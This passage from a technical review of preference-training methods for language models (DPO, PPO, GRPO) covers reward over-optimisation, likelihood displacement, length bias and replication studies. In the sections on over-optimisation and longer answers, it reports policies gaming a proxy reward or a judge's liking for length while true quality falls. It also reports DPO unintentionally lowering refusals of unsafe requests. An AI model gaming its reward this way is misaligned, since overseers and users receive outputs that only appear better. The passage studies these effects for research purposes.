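To explain their online result, Zhang and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues' *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). It finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and that online DPO reduces in theory to supervised fine-tuning on them. A short calculation shows how such a reduction can arise. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1,

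$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the average log-probability gradients for winners and losers add up to zero, so lowering the losers' log probability has the same average effect as raising the winners'. While the policy and the reference agree, the DPO loss also gives every pair the same weight, so the average update is the same as it would be from imitating the winners.

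Imitating winners need not give poor results. A response wins by beating another response from the same policy, so imitating winners weights each response by its chance of winning, which is equivalent to a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. This is a plausible reason why online DPO and GRPO performed so similarly for Lanchantin and colleagues, but it does not explain the Danish result.

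The equivalence does not hold for offline data, where the two gradients need not cancel. In the multilingual experiments, imitating only the best of the 64 responses did not change EuroLLM-9B's average score, while offline DPO raised it slightly. But the imitation runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than the DPO runs, so imitation may work better than these results suggest.

### More problems, opposite trends

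The most striking result against online reinforcement learning is in Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained models on 100, 500 or 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and report these accuracies:

| Method | 100 problems | 500 problems | 7,500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |
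| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |

DPO improved steadily with more data, while GRPO improved and then fell back to where it had started. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to missing gradients. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the model's attempts are all right or all wrong. With eight attempts, the chance of this is less than 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it 95% of the time. Their DPO runs had a verified correct solution and an incorrect one for each problem, so every problem provided a training signal.

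That is an advantage of prepared pairs, but it doesn't explain the 22-point loss. A batch with no gradient leaves the policy roughly unchanged, so performance would plateau rather than fall. Online DPO can also get batches with no gradient, yet in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments both it and GRPO improved on a much larger set of problems.

It is also unclear what the accuracies measure. The paper describes a held-out test of 100 problems in which the model gets a point each time it assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to an incorrect one, without having to solve the problem itself. If the table uses this test, guessing would score 50%, and DPO would have an advantage because it trains on exactly this kind of comparison. GRPO's 48% would also be very weak evidence of how well it solves problems, since Tang and colleagues found that online policies ranked pairs no better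 than chance and still wrote better responses than offline ones.

A separate experiment in the paper gives a better idea of when fresh data stops helping. Over successive rounds of training, with eight attempts at each of the 7,500 problems, the share of problems covered rose from 37% to 56% by the fourth round and did not rise in the fifth. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the remaining problems were too hard for the model to solve even occasionally. The model can't learn much about those from more of its own samples, though it might from someone else's solutions.

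### Old responses with a moving reference

All these loops need new responses, which take time to generate. Liu and colleagues argue that much of the benefit is available without them. They start from prospect theory, the account of human choice that also inspired KTO. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of typical ones, and the researchers argue that fresh samples from a policy are closer than old data to what people believe the policy can produce. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates this distortion.

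Two practical changes follow, and both can be applied to DPO, KTO or GRPO. The first is to copy the policy's weights into the reference policy every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With $k=1$, the reference is always one step behind. The second is to limit each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to a range from 0.22 to 4.48 before it enters the loss, so a token whose ratio falls outside that range contributes no gradient.

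For the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The offline data contained responses from other models, while the online runs sampled new responses from the policy. Both used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to determine the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the two changes, the offline versions matched the online ones. Adding the changes to online training improved results only slightly.

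Most of the gain came from updating the reference, although this alone did not close the gap. The weight that the DPO loss gives a pair falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Copying the policy into the reference resets the margins to zero, so the pairs regain their influence. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a fixed set of mathematics pairs. DPO's accuracy, apparently at ranking solutions, was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% when they updated the reference every 2,000 steps and 73% when they updated it every 200.

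The drawback of a moving reference is that it no longer ties the policy to its starting point. It limits only how far the policy moves between one copy and the next, and many small moves can add up to a large one. Training then no longer solves the KL-penalised problem from which DPO is derived.

Given these results, part of the original gap between online and offline training probably came from the moving reference rather than from fresh responses. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, only online training includes a moving reference, so the factor of 1.3 to 1.6 combines both effects. The moving reference can't explain the whole gap in general, because Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs gained so much from fresh responses with the reference fixed.

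Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The modified offline version took about twice as long as offline GRPO, making it over six times faster than online training. For mathematics, Liu and colleagues still sampled from the policy, but only every 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO got significantly worse under this schedule. With the two changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 59.3% of the MATH500 test problems, the same as with fully online GRPO. This required renewing the reference less often, every 12 to 24 steps, because renewing it at every step made the reward collapse.

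The experiments are weak evidence for the psychological theory. None of them measures how people perceive a model's responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a curve from studies of monetary bets also holds for text. The method may work simply because it keeps the gradients from vanishing and prevents large changes to single tokens.

### Which data qualify

Liu and colleagues caution that their method does not work with just any offline data. The best predictor they found was how probable the responses were under the starting model. They sorted the data by average log probability per token, and training on the lowest quarter, between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Those values correspond to a geometric mean token probability of between 36% and 70%. Offline data can thus replace fresh samples when the policy could plausibly have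 generated similar responses.

The successful online runs met this condition automatically, as did runs that renewed their responses every 10 or even 100 updates. These runs also had a labeller that remained reliable on the policy's new responses, either a program that checks answers or a reward model that generalised well enough. For checkable problems, the model had to succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Where these conditions held, the DPO loss used fresh data about as well as GRPO did. Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model Liu and colleagues tried their method on had 27 billion.

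## Measurements of training stability

In runs described earlier, DPO left one Code Llama model writing meaningless fragments of code, and PPO failed to improve a Qwen model that had not been through SFT. Researchers call a method unstable if its runs may fail to converge without careful tuning, which is PPO's reputation, or if they may converge smoothly to a model that does not behave as intended. Direct methods usually lower their loss easily, but a model with a low loss can still behave badly in several ways. Full RLHF can produce some of the same bad behaviour.

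### Getting PPO to converge

Xu and colleagues, whose PPO models beat DPO at programming, began with a version of PPO that made the model worse, then added three changes one at a time, keeping each one. The programming columns below show the share of APPS problems for which at least one of five programs from Code Llama 34B was correct. The last column shows the average score from a separate reward model for Llama 2 7B's dialogue.

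| Training | Introductory problems | Competition problems | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Plain PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Plain PPO more than halved the number of introductory problems the model could solve, but in dialogue it achieved 94% of the final gain. The amount of tuning PPO needs therefore varies a lot with the task, or perhaps with the model, since the two experiments used different models.

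Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose 5 of 64 programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 10, and the rest earn 0. If an untrained value network predicts 0 for every program, the passing programs have advantages of 10 and the failing ones 0, so nothing discourages the failures. After normalisation, the advantages are about 3.4 and −0.3. GRPO already does a version of this by normalising scores within each group of responses.

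Plain PPO used batches of 64 responses, whereas Xu and colleagues' default was 512. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the gradient, which matters most when successes are rare. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512.

The moving reference model is an exponential moving average of the policy, so its weights gradually shift towards the policy's during training. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference would keep a fast-improving policy too close to the SFT model. As noted earlier for DPO with a moving reference, the drawback is that the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

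The changes were cumulative, so the table does not isolate the effect of each. For example, larger batches might have recovered much of the lost performance without normalisation. The results show that PPO collapsed on code because of its configuration, but they come from models released in 2023 and do not show how often current implementations still collapse.

Once tuned, PPO depended less on its starting model than DPO did. With Code Llama 13B, DPO solved 12.8% of APPS problems when it started from an SFT model and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model, while PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. In the safety experiment, extra SFT on safe responses raised DPO's share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%, while PPO stayed above 99% with or without it. DPO was less sensitive to β than PPO, though the differences on APPS were small for both.

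### Over-optimising a reward model

A PPO run can also converge well and still make the responses worse, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained a policy against each smaller model with PPO. During PPO training, the policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

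With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the score is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$, and the peak is very sensitive to $b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.79 at 20 nats.

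More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes through the same data made no difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

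The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from diverging too far, but practitioners still have to choose the limit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how that choice should depend on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can improve the average reward by more than

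$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Under this bound, divergence beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ brings no further benefit. For $p = 0.001$ and $M = 100{,}000$ comparisons, this threshold is 5.3 nats and the greatest possible gain is 3.3 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise them only to 7.6 nats and 3.9 standard deviations. The bound holds for any way of learning from the comparisons, so within this model it applies equally to DPO and full RLHF.

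Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest model, this explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Both fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

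These experiments picked or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The largest selection they tried, the best of 8,192 responses, corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the original policy. The experiments are good evidence that data still limits how far one can optimise against a current reward model, but weaker evidence about what happens late in a long PPO run.

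### How the chosen response can lose probability

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they are prone to likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in a pair, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traced this to how a network represents text. To illustrate, suppose a much simplified network represents a prompt as a single number, $h$, and each one-word answer has a fixed weight: −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". A word's score is its weight times $h$, plus a constant, and the model converts scores to probabilities in the usual way.

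Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $h$, because the weight for "No" is higher by −2 − (−3) = 1. But a higher $h$ favours "Yes" most of all.

| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After $h$ rises by 1 | 22% | 2% | 76% |

The log ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown by 1. With β = 1, this lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.31, so training has gone well as measured by the loss.

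The result would be much better if "Yes" were the rejected answer. The difference in weights would then be −4, so lowering $h$ by a quarter would gain the same margin and leave 79% for "No", 19% for "Never" and 2% for "Yes". The chosen answer would still lose a little probability, but to a word with a similar meaning. The damage in the table comes from contrasting two answers that are too similar.

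Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never". These figures are averages over ten prompts. Since each run used one prompt and one pair of tokens, the effect does not require long responses or conflicting examples.

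For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how alike the two members of a pair look to the model. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the network's hidden vectors over the token positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher value means that the responses are more alike and that displacement should be worse. Computing it takes one pass through the data before training.

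One test of CHES ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their scores and trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the higher a set's scores, the less likely the chosen responses were after training. The sets with the highest scores made the chosen responses much less likely than before, and those with the lowest made them more likely. Two simpler measures did not predict the result. One was the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024. The other compared only the final hidden vectors.

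However, CHES partly measures length. In current models, nearly all hidden vectors point in broadly similar directions, so a pair scores high when the rejected response is longer. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that corrects for length.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

A preferred response can lose probability to a paraphrase without harm. To find a case where the loss is harmful, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over a response that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

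Gemma and Llama already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts DPO contrasted one refusal with another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Nothing in the data favoured complying over refusing, and training had no other goal that might have competed with safety.

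In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, as did training only on pairs of two compliant responses. Choosing the winners of these pairs at random made little difference, which suggests that the drop came from the similarity of the responses and not from how the reward model ranked refusals.

One of the three remedies compared was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES, most of which contrasted a refusal with a compliant response. Refusal rates then rose, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well. The rates began to fall when more were kept, so the method needs a dataset large enough to remain useful after most of its pairs are removed.

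Another remedy, which Pal and colleagues and several other groups had proposed, adds the chosen response's likelihood to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the example with "No" and "Never", the added term penalises the fall in "No" from 80% to 22%. For any λ above about 0.3, this penalty outweighs the improvement in the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The term also pushes the policy to imitate the chosen responses, whatever their quality.

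The third remedy replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. DPO on these pairs made the chosen responses more likely and did not reduce refusals. This result is in some tension with the evidence that a model learns best from its own responses. Two samples from one policy tend to be similar, and that similarity causes displacement. Online training might limit the harm, because a model that started to comply would soon produce pairs that contrast compliance with refusal. Razin and colleagues generated their data only once, so they did not test this.

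### Is displacement still a problem?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat displacement as unsolved, though not all of them add new measurements. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), for instance, illustrates it with Razin and colleagues' Gemma model from 2024. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites many earlier reports that DPO drives the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and tries to remedy this with a different divergence penalty.

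*ACPO* (2026) contains a new measurement from a model that handles both images and text. With ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps, along with that of the rejected ones. The paper's method applies most of the change to the rejected response, and with it the chosen response's reward levelled off at a high value. The fall in the chosen responses' reward has therefore persisted in at least one recent type of model, and developers who use ordinary DPO still have reason to check for it.

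A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a fault, though. In the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. If those rewards predict that a response will win 80% of its comparisons and it wins only 60%, the step correctly lowers its probability.

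Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a more general reason. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so the reference policy writes responses much like them. The average log ratio on the chosen responses is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

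This average starts at zero, and any change to the policy must lower it. In the experiments, models improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after that likelihood had fallen past a certain point.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The same rise and fall appears in plots of quality against KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero beyond a fixed margin, and tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

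For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then declined, much as the gold score had under PPO. With a small β, which allows more divergence, the best model often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest model over-optimised least. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model helps but a larger policy makes little difference. In a direct method, one network is both the reward model and the policy, so it makes sense that the larger models over-optimised less.

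Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the good fit does not prove that the cause is the same. Rafailov and colleagues blame the poor coverage described earlier, and reproduced the problem with a small recurrent network and a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

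Early stopping is the obvious remedy, but developers can't tell from the training statistics when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate responses from several saved versions of the model and have a person or another model judge them. This requires some of the generation that DPO was supposed to avoid, though far less than PPO needs.

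### Margins that grow without limit

When labels are unanimous, DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, whereas IPO has a finite target margin. Under DPO, the probabilities become extreme long before the loss levels off. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward margin of 5 means the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of $e^{50}$ since the start of training. The loss on that pair is still 0.007, so increasing the margin would lower it further.

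IPO's finite target helped in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, where IPO models stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO or SLiC models with the same β, and over-optimised less. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model hardly over-optimised at all. Over-optimisation still occurred when Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss to compare online and offline training, and the win rate eventually fell in every case.

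Limiting the margin does not prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. In the example with "No" and "Never", training increased the log ratio by 1, which is IPO's target when τ = 0.5, so the policy that answers "Yes" 76% of the time has an IPO loss of zero. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their single-prompt experiments with IPO.

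### Longer answers

DPO also makes responses longer, out of proportion to the length differences in the preference data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two standard datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as the chosen or rejected responses, and a smaller β made them even longer.

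On HH-RLHF this happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, although the answers kept getting longer. GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, so Park and colleagues suspect that much of DPO's quick early success in such tests is due to longer answers.

The length bias was hard to see in the training data, where the implicit reward had little or no correlation with response length. On the policy's own responses, however, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in the implicit reward. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on held-out pairs would have missed the problem.

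Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then derives the DPO loss again. The result has one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The length penalty has a plus sign because it works through each pair's weight in the gradient. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1, so the pair's weight at the start of training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

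With the length term, answers stayed close to the length of the SFT model's. Overall win rates rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Models with the length term and a small β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. Their win rate on HH-RLHF also kept improving over two passes through the data, whereas that of ordinary DPO had stopped improving.

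SimPO's averaging over tokens is another remedy. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a method that reduces the part of the likelihood that depends on length alone, and reports better results than existing methods with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

Full RLHF also lengthens answers, since a reward model can learn the same bias from the same judgements. In full RLHF, a developer can correct the reward model or subtract a length penalty from its score. The problem has persisted in later models and after the switch to fresh data, as responses also grew in Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs in 2025.

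Controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added Park and colleagues' length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the decline may even have been worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models that β kept closer to the reference. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones. Length is a likely example, and a policy penalised for length can still exploit the next simplest feature.

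## Replications: where reported gains fail to transfer

A paper that introduces a preference-training method usually shows it beating DPO on one or two models. Several groups have since compared many methods side by side and found that such gains often don't hold when the model, model size, task or judge changes. But these comparisons also have faults, and some of the differences they report come from the settings rather than the methods.

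### Rankings at four model sizes

The broadest test of model size is Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, from March 2026. Li did about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, all with the same code and optimiser. The preference pairs came from models' own attempts at the GSM8K training problems, and SFT used the reference solutions.

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts a correct number elsewhere in the response. SGRPO is the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier.

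| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | Not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not run | Not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | Not reported | 80.2 | 82.5 |
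| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Under strict scoring, SimPO was the worst offline method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT fell from the best offline method at 1.5B and 3B to the worst at 7B. Li concludes that results from small models do not predict which method will work best on a larger one.

SimPO's rise depends on the scoring rule. With flexible scoring at 7B, DPO leads and SimPO is less than a point above SFT. Neither rule is ideal. The flexible one takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it can mark a correct response wrong if the model keeps writing. Even with strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points on 1,319 problems, or about 1.4 standard errors. SFT's fall is better supported, because SFT comes last at 7B under both rules.

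The 3B results are weak evidence of mathematical ability. The untrained model usually gave its answer in the wrong format, which is why its strict and flexible scores are 52 points apart. SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score by about 20 points.

The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li repeated three of the 3B runs with LoRA and got nearly the same scores as with full training. But the 3B scores measured only format, so this is weaker evidence that LoRA wasn't the cause. The 7B models may also have had much more training. On one processor, SFT took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, a far bigger gap than the difference in size would explain.

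Li attributes about 50 points of accuracy to scale and about 1 point to the choice of loss function. But most of the 50-point gain was present before any preference training. Between 3B and 7B, the strict score rose by 68 points for DPO with LoRA and by 65 points for the model without preference training.

### Nineteen alternatives to DPO

Li also trained 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, on the 1.5B model, with five random seeds each. With 19 alternatives tested against DPO, at least one was likely to look better by chance, so Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

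This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because DPO's own accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With that much noise and five runs each, an alternative would have needed to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass the test. Li states that the design could reliably detect a difference of 1 point, which is inconsistent with those standard deviations. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and a variant called DPOP scored 3.9 points higher. Either gain could be real. ORPO's score of 53.9% is close to the 54.4% from SFT alone, so its advantage over DPO here may come from the imitation term in its loss.

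Li also found that the training code had not passed the seeds to the part that orders the data, so many supposedly separate runs were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the main 1.5B runs and some of the 3B runs. In the experiment with 20 losses, 12 versions ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds. Identical runs should get identical test scores, yet Li reports a nonzero standard deviation in accuracy for every version, so it is unclear what some of these standard deviations measure.

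### Was SimPO given a fair test?

Li's table of settings gives β = 0.1 for SimPO as well as for DPO, IPO and KTO, but SimPO needs a larger β than DPO. DPO multiplies β by a log ratio summed over the whole response, which can easily reach tens of nats, while SimPO multiplies it by a per-token average, which is far smaller.

SimPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Delta m)$, where $\Delta m$ is the average log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The next table compares Li's settings with more typical ones.

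| Difference per token, $\Delta m$ | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With Li's settings, the loss keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates clearly. The required margin γ corresponds to a difference of 5 nats per token, so tokens in the chosen response would have to be about 148 times as likely, on average, as those in the rejected one. This could well damage a small model, because SimPO has no reference policy to keep it close to its starting point.

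Other researchers use much larger values of β. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 1.0 to 2.5, a range they took from earlier work. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched more widely and got the best results on Llama and Mistral models with β between 0.5 and 2. For mathematics with Qwen2.5, the model family Li used, the best value was 20, the highest they tried. They also cite a recommendation by Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, to keep γ/β at 0.5; the ratio in Li's runs was 5.

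Li writes that the 20 losses ran with their published default settings, but the listed β = 0.1 for SimPO seems inconsistent with that. The poor results at 1.5B are therefore weak evidence against SimPO itself. However, the settings can't fully explain those results, because the listed β did no comparable harm at 7B.

SimPO's first-place ranking at 7B did not replicate either. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method on mathematics data with Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K and DPO scored 83.0%. They started from the base model and used different training problems, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

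### What remains after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of offline losses, using about 651 GPU-days. They tested eight losses, generally with six or more values of β and several learning rates each. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, normally combine preference training with SFT and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT into a separate first stage and added a β, so that all eight methods had the same form.

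Tuning β alone, rather than fixing it at 1, raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because their losses depend on the difference between two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, and their losses add up a separate term for each response. The chat columns show length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics columns show average accuracy on six benchmarks.

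| Method | Type | Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
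| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

No method beats DPO consistently. ORPO has the highest score on the 8B model, but its three best configurations average 25.7, the lowest such average among the four pairwise methods.

The split between pairwise and pointwise methods is better supported. On the 8B chat model and the 14B mathematics model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this result would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time on any one model. The split also appeared on Mistral 7B, but there is little or no gap on the smaller models in the table.

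Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the split to how the losses respond when both scores shift together. Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 1. If both fall by 1, a pairwise loss doesn't change. ASFT's loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, drops from 1.36 to 0.82, although the model has learned nothing new about which response is better. Pointwise methods therefore use some of the model's capacity to fit the overall level of its scores. In a simulation with very small networks, this hurt only the mid-sized ones, because the smallest couldn't learn the task anyway and the largest had enough capacity for both.

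That would explain why small models show no gap, but the theory is easy to fit to results after the fact because nobody can say in advance whether a given model and dataset count as intermediate.

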